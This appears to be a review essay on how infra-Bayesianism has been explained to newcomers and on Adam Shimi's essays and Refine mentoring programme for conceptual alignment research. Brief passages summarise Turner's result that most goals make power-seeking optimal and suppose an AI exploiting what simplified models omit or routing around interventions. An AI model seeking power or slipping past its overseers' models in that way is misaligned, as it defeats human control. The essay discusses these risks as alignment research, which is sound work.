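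None of this would teach anyone to prove things with the theory. *Infra-Exercises, Part 1* (Appel, Parker and Garrod, 2022) is a problem sheet that leads readers to invent most of the basic mathematics themselves. It addressed Demski's forgetfulness better than another essay would have. But Appel had already found that the exercises varied unpredictably in difficulty, and that feedback was scarce because giving it required working through them all.

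*Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (2022), a series of videos made during a summer research fellowship with Appel as mentor, came out three weeks later. Its makers had first spent a combined 400 hours or so learning the theory. Some of the intended viewers wanted to use the theory in their own research, and for them the videos were meant to be a "base camp" before the exercises and the original posts. Jack, one of the makers, said they chose video because alignment teaching had neglected it and because it felt more personal.

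### From a bounty to a new introduction

Even so, Wentworth was offering a $500 bounty in March 2023 for an explanation of infra-Bayesianism in the language of game theory. More explanations appeared that year, mostly for narrower audiences. David Matolcsi's *A very non-technical explanation of the basics of infra-Bayesianism* (2023), a nine-minute introduction, came out two months after his long and mostly critical review of the theory.

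In August, Lorxus took the opposite approach with *Untangling Infrabayesianism*, a "redistillation" of about 12,000 words plus a lot of mathematics. One reader, who knew some linear algebra but no measure theory, could follow neither the original nor this version. The reader was tempted to think of the theory as keeping a set of distributions, eliminating those the evidence rules out, and choosing by the worst of the rest, but correctly suspected that this was wrong. That description leaves out both the scaling and the number *b*.

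Lorxus recommended a companion piece for such readers, *An Elementary Introduction to Infra-Bayesianism* by CharlesRW (2023). It is pitched at roughly the level of a high-school probability class and has simple exercises with answers at the back, though the answers were unfinished when CharlesRW posted it "80%-baked".

Kosoy's own teaching reached the public in *Video lectures on the learning-theoretic agenda* (2024), recorded for MATS scholars. These cover Kosoy's wider research programme.

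The most complete introduction is now Brittany Gelb's. Its first part, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, begins with the failings of Bayesianism and shows how Omega can exploit a Bayesian called Bob. Omega asks one of two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. Bob can bet on an answer or refuse, and he wins $1.10 if he is right and loses $1 if he is wrong. He assumes that his bet doesn't affect the true answer, so any bet looks worth five cents on average. But Omega is good at predicting both the answers and Bob's bets. Bob has only a one-in-four chance of being right about both questions, and otherwise Omega can ask one that he will get wrong. His average result is then:

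$$\tfrac14(1.10)-\tfrac34(1)=-0.475$$

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, considers every way Omega's choice of question might depend on the answers. Every bet has an expected loss in at least one of these cases, so she refuses to bet and loses nothing.

A reader can follow this without measure theory or the Nirvana trick. One commenter called the post the best explanation of the subject they had seen. The remaining parts of Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) cover ordinary reinforcement learning, then credal sets, then decision processes built from them. Much of the middle is about learning and regret, which Shimi's path doesn't include. Only the fifth part goes beyond credal sets and discusses Newcomb's problem. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute commissioned the work, Gelb continued it at CORAL, and Kosoy supplied comments and mathematical examples, an arrangement close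 to Wentworth's adjunct role.

LessWrong's scores for the main explanations are:

| Explanation | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Shimi, 2021 | 61 | 0 |
| Jan, May 2022 | 41 | 3 |
| Larsen, May 2022 | 42 | 9 |
| *Infra-Exercises*, September 2022 | 62 | 10 |
| Video series, September 2022 | 140 | 6 |
| Matolcsi, April 2023 | 66 | 14 |
| Lorxus, August 2023 | 29 | 22 |
| CharlesRW, September 2023 | 16 | 0 |
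| Gelb, first part, May 2025 | 57 | 3 |
| Gelb, fifth part, December 2025 | 16 | 2 |

Demski's advertisement has 130 points, more than any of the written explanations. People seem to have wanted to understand the theory, but Gelb's falling scores suggest that fewer wanted the technical parts.

Technical work by new people is better evidence than points that the theory has become easier to learn. Until the end of 2021, the only technical posts listed on LessWrong were by Kosoy and Appel. Since then, Yegreg has written on quantum mechanics, Hannah Gabor on bargaining, and Marcus Ogren on infra-Bayesian physicalism, Kosoy's extension of the theory to agents that reason about a world they are part of. The basic ideas have become easier to learn from reading alone, but for research-level skill, training and personal contact may have mattered more than any of the written explanations. Yegreg's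 first post came out of a SERI MATS research sprint, Gabor commented on Gelb's drafts, and Ogren edited Kosoy's lectures.

### What has dated in Shimi's post

Kosoy and Appel say in a notice on the first post of their sequence that they "currently don't recommend this sequence as an introduction". They call its notation obsolete, say they didn't optimise it for teaching, and refer newcomers to Gelb.

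This affects Shimi's post more than most because he wrote it as a guide to that sequence. His references to numbered definitions and theorems now send beginners to posts that Kosoy and Appel advise them not to start with. The references are still useful to specialists, since the sequence contains some results that Kosoy and Appel say nobody has covered elsewhere.

Shimi's account of realizability still holds, as do his reasons for not updating each distribution separately and his picture of an infradistribution as a concave curve. Pseudocausality is also still part of the theory, and Gelb's last part ends with a theorem that depends on it. But Appel wrote in a later review that the Nirvana trick had gone from a "weird hack that happens to work" to something that follows directly from the most elegant form of the mathematics.

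The research has also moved away from what Shimi spends most time on, the conditions for a general infradistribution, which he works through one at a time. In the comments on Demski's advertisement, Kosoy wrote that good learning algorithms seem more important in practice than a good update rule, and that early progress on them pointed to objects even narrower than credal sets. A newcomer who follows Gelb can learn about regret, learnability and planning with credal sets before needing anything more general.

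## What did Shimi say the field needs, and what did Refine show?

In his essays on how alignment research makes progress, Shimi argues mainly for more people trying a wider variety of approaches, and he set up Refine to produce such people. He is often credited with the view that distillation is essential infrastructure for a young field, which would fit with his having written "Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped", but it is not his main argument in these essays.

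### The shortage of conceptual research

In August 2021, Shimi divided alignment research into conceptual and applied work, partly to settle a quarrel. If only conceptual research succeeded, people would know what to do but lack the means to do it in time, while success in applied research alone would give them models they could work with but no principled idea of what to be careful about. He concluded that neither kind is the "real" alignment research, though he admitted he had called conceptual work that when frustrated.

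Shimi thought conceptual research had fallen far behind applied research. In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which did conceptual research, was almost the whole field. By 2021 applied research had many more researchers and publications and much more prestige. Applied research fits within machine learning, uses experiments and needs skills that universities teach. Conceptual research relied on the few newcomers who had "bashed their heads long enough against the Alignment Forum" to work out what was going on.

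To address this, Shimi asks researchers to think together about how to improve conceptual research. The only specific idea he discusses is his earlier proposal for a journal or conference. He doesn't propose better explanations, though they are an obvious remedy.

In the comments, Shimi told Rob Bensinger of MIRI that the institute's work had once made him think he needed very advanced mathematics to contribute anything. People he mentored had the same impression. He now thought that the informal intuition was what mattered and that mathematics was a tool for making it clearer. He took the same approach to infra-Bayesianism, avoiding the functional analysis so that readers could get to the ideas.

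### Explaining what kind of argument someone is making

In a later essay, Shimi compares alignment to curing a disease that hasn't appeared yet. Nobody can collect data on the disease or test a drug against it. Alignment researchers likewise can't test their theories on AI systems that don't exist, or try out a solution and fix whatever breaks. They can experiment on current systems and simplified problems, but then they have to argue that the results carry over.

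Shimi concludes that alignment researchers should borrow ways of producing knowledge from any field that has useful ones. But researchers seldom make clear which approach they are using, which makes their work hard to teach, discuss and criticise. To illustrate, he re-explains three well-known arguments using theoretical computer science, which studies what computers can calculate and how long it takes.

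Nick Bostrom argued that some intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources, are useful for a wide range of final goals. Alex Turner and colleagues proved a version of this. Under certain symmetry conditions, if someone takes any goal and shuffles which outcomes it rewards, most of the shuffled versions make it optimal to seek power. This doesn't mean that every goal leads to power-seeking, or that people are likely to choose one that does.

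Shimi compares Turner's result to an explanation of why the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving optimisation problems, is fast in practice although it takes exponentially long on its worst inputs. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng showed that these inputs are so isolated that a little random noise usually turns them into easy ones. In Turner's result, the goals that don't encourage power-seeking are similarly isolated, so they exist but are hard to hit.

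Shimi's second example is Goodhart's law. When people optimise hard for a proxy for what they want, the proxy tends to diverge from the real goal. Someone might object that human values keep changing, so there is no fixed target for the proxy to miss. Shimi answers that a moving target is presumably harder to hit than a fixed one, so a difficulty with fixed targets should apply to moving ones too. He acknowledges that people dispute whether moving targets are harder.

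The last example is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any level of competence can go with almost any goal. Shimi treats it as a counter to one kind of optimistic argument, that a competent AI will do what people want because it will understand what they want. Exceptions to the thesis, such as a goal that requires some minimum competence, don't strengthen that argument.

This essay is distillation, since Shimi explains what other people's results do and don't establish. He uses the word himself, writing that such analysis is for "clarifying and distilling results" and also for showing how an argument might fail.

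### Productive mistakes

In April 2022 Shimi wrote *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* for Conjecture. He wouldn't have bet on any existing alignment proposal, but he thought the field was making progress because science usually advances through ideas that are wrong in useful ways. Copernicus's Sun-centred astronomy, for example, at first predicted observations less well than Ptolemy's. Shimi argued that Einstein was less gifted at mathematics than Poincaré but better at finding clues in the physics people already knew. He thought any one approach eventually yields less new evidence, so he preferred a variety of researchers to ten copies of the best one.

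He applied this to seven research programmes, including infra-Bayesianism. He worried that it didn't tackle how to infer human values, and that it aimed for "too much generality at the cost of shareability". But he expected progress from it, because the mathematics was powerful and well suited to the realizability problem. His complaint about shareability concerns the theory itself, so a better explanation could only partly answer it.

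One reader agreed that variety was valuable but warned that people who aim for it directly may give up careful reasoning too early. The reader also pointed out that many ideas that looked like garbage at first turned out to be garbage. I think this is a serious problem for Shimi's argument, because his examples are ideas that turned out well, and he doesn't say how many equally unpromising ones led nowhere. Finally, the reader noted that past mistakes could count as productive if they solved any important problem, whereas alignment researchers have to solve a particular one.

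### Unnoticed assumptions and habits

Two months later, in *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, Shimi listed six assumptions that scientists and engineers can often make safely but alignment researchers should question:

| Assumption | Reason to question it |
|---|---|
| The problem has known limits | Nobody knows how strongly a future AI could optimise the world, beyond what physics allows |
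| Researchers can study the thing directly | AI systems of the kind that worried Shimi didn't exist yet |
| They can fail and try again | The first failure might be catastrophic |
| Present behaviour is a good guide to the future | Strong optimisation makes improbable outcomes likely |
| They can study the problem in isolation | An AI might exploit whatever a simplified model leaves out |
| Interventions have straightforward effects | An AI might find another route to the same result |

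The doubts can reinforce each other. For example, if nobody can limit how bad the first failure would be, it is also unsafe to wait for a dangerous system to appear and then study it directly.

Conjecture expected all six assumptions to fail by default, but Shimi mainly wanted researchers who relied on them to argue for them openly. He hoped the list would help newcomers avoid common mistakes, though he called it far from enough to teach them how. In a footnote, he added that most of the ideas had appeared elsewhere and that his contribution was to make the assumptions explicit and bring them together.

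The third Conjecture essay, *Methodological Therapy* (Shimi, 2022), is about researchers' habits. It starts from interviews with researchers, including Kosoy, Demski and Wentworth. The interviewees often described four activities as difficult and demanding: running experiments, formalising intuitions, combining scattered insights into a coherent whole, and proving theorems. Shimi and his two colleagues on Conjecture's epistemology team, Lucas Teixeira and Daniel Clothiaux, thought none of these was strictly necessary for producing knowledge. Einstein, for instance, developed relativity without new experiments, and Faraday worked out the principles of electromagnetism without formal mathematics.

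The team wanted to find habits that researchers had stopped noticing, such as assuming that they must prove a statement to learn whether it is true. It then wanted to offer alternatives from the history of science. A commenter objected that every historical example used at least one of the four activities, so the examples could equally show how important these activities are. The objection is fair, because the fact that Einstein managed without new experiments and Faraday without formal mathematics doesn't show that anyone could manage without both.

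The team planned to help established researchers first and newcomers later. It had only three members, and they expected that tools for experts would help them build tools for everyone else.

### Is the usual view of Shimi right?

The view that distillation is essential infrastructure is an inference from Shimi's work. He wrote a long distillation himself, complained that conceptual research was hard to enter, and thought that unstated methods made the field hard to teach. The view does not appear in these essays or in his comments under the 2021 post.

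But *Methodological Therapy* counts against the stronger version of the view. Shimi's list of activities that research can sometimes do without includes combining scattered insights, which is one thing a good distillation does. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that he thought poor communication was holding the field back and spent some of his own time on the problem.

A comment on Demski's advertisement comes closer to the usual view, saying that infra-Bayesianism needs "a lot of translation effort" before supporters of other approaches will find it palatable. The comment's authorship is unconfirmed, so it isn't evidence of what Shimi thought. *The benefits of distillation in research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, states the view explicitly. It argues that distillation has "multiplicative benefits" for alignment because it prevents duplicated work, helps researchers reach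 the right questions sooner and makes the field easier to enter.

### How Refine worked

Shimi put his ideas into practice at Refine, which ran from August to October 2022 with money from the Long-Term Future Fund. He explained the plan in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022). Most programmes for new conceptual researchers relied on mentors with existing research agendas, so students learned to see the problem as their mentors did and found it hard to explore very different approaches. People who started out alone got almost no feedback. Others stayed away because they wrongly thought they had to know all the earlier literature, master mathematics and philosophy, or have a background in machine learning.

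Refine was meant to avoid these problems. Shimi modelled it on startup incubators and selected people first for resourcefulness, then for unusual ideas, and last for understanding of alignment. The five participants were Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two already knew the field well, two had thought a lot about alignment on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

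Before the programme began, a reading group covered five posts by researchers with different views of the problem. The plan then set aside one week for the history and philosophy of science and one for how alignment researchers produce knowledge. For the remaining ten weeks, participants would propose ideas and discuss with Shimi what each idea assumed, what was interesting about it and where it failed. They would then either pursue the questions this raised or write up the idea and move on to another.

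Shimi was what he called a generalist mentor, someone who could see merits and faults in almost any approach. He hoped this kind of mentoring would pass on fewer fixed assumptions and take less of the specialists' time. Five established researchers agreed to evaluate at least some of the work at the end: Kosoy, Wentworth, Steve Byrnes, Evan Hubinger and Ramana Kumar.

The stated aim was new and varied research. Participants studied existing work to prepare for this, and nobody asked them to produce distillations.

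### What happened

In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (November 2022), Shimi scored the programme 0 out of 5 on its goal of producing researchers with radically different agendas of their own. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these weren't radically different from established approaches. One was still developing an idea. Another had found a neglected opportunity in field-building (helping the research community grow), and the last felt they needed more skills before working directly on alignment.

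Shimi still saw a lot of good in the results. The participants had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, become more productive and met many other researchers. In an exit survey, all of them said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would have done otherwise. Several alignment researchers thought the participants understood the problem deeply by the end. Shimi noted that some of the participants had already worked in alignment before Refine, and that feedback from other researchers was negative. He didn't report what each of the five evaluators had concluded.

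The survey and the score are weak evidence of whether the method works. The survey had five respondents and no comparison group. The score came only weeks after a three-month programme, which is very early to expect a radically new research agenda.

Shimi blamed the failure on not trying hard enough to recruit the kind of people he wanted. He had advertised mainly on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities with a strong interest in AI risk. The applicants were therefore alike in many ways, and he wasn't going to find a linguist or a sociologist among them. He also thought he should have put more weight on choosing people who wanted to start conceptual work at once, could handle the strain of working independently, had their own ideas, and could learn from mistakes. Most participants did well on these criteria, but each needed to improve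 on at least one.

His last criticism was of the teaching. He and the participants had mostly discussed *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* and another of his frameworks, and given feedback on ideas. He now thought they should have begun with explicit exercises, trying to find as many holes as possible in existing models of alignment, and "a sweeping tour of the state of the art". This was close to his original plan in April, which set aside a month for studying the main approaches and their assumptions. By July he had cut the opening stage to two weeks and given half of it to the history and philosophy of science.

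Shimi wrote that Refine's participants would have needed much less "translation effort" from mentors if they had been better grounded from the start. He meant the work of turning a newcomer's idea into something relevant to alignment. Distillation goes the other way, explaining existing research to newcomers, but good distillation early on might have saved the mentors some of that work.

Shimi also came to doubt Refine's goal of training people to find new directions, because it left them to work out later what would actually solve alignment, which is the hardest question. He thought this could make sense if there was plenty of time, or if he had no plan of his own. But he expected there might be little time, and he already had a plan in his epistemology team's research. He also thought he was worse at field-building than almost everyone else he knew who did it. SERI MATS was already training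 conceptual researchers well, so he planned no second cohort of Refine. He told a commenter that the main thing MATS probably wouldn't replace was Refine's attempt to reach people with very different backgrounds.

### How much should newcomers learn first?

The plan and the retrospective seem to disagree about how much existing research newcomers need. The plan warned against trying to read everything and against absorbing a mentor's assumptions. The retrospective recommended teaching more of the existing research, and teaching it earlier. A distillation could also pass on assumptions, because its author decides which ideas are central and how to describe the problem, though Shimi doesn't make this point.

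These positions conflict less than they seem to. Shimi had always thought newcomers needed a few key ideas, and a quick tour covers far less than the whole literature. Comparing several approaches also makes it easier to notice what each one assumes. An explanation of a single theory can help too if it states the theory's assumptions, as Shimi's post on infra-Bayesianism did.

Someone still has to choose what goes into the tour. Refine's participants had a generalist mentor so that they wouldn't inherit a specialist's view of the problem, but they spent much of their time on his frameworks and may have inherited his view instead. Shimi doesn't discuss this possibility in the retrospective, and it's impossible to tell from one small cohort whether it affected the results.

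### Shimi's later writing

Shimi's later work on method is less closely tied to alignment. In *A Methodologist's Apology*, on his blog For Methods, he asks why the methods behind a field's successes fail to solve its open problems. His example is physicists, who have some of the most powerful tools in science but have struggled with social science, medicine and AI alignment. The blog's name is a reply to *Against Method*, by the philosopher Paul Feyerabend.

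Shimi has also written that he has moved from studying how people gain knowledge in general to studying methods themselves. He began with methods for reconstructing family trees, which biologists use for species, linguists for languages and textual scholars for manuscripts. He still explains other people's work, but he does it to find out how the methods work and what they have in common.
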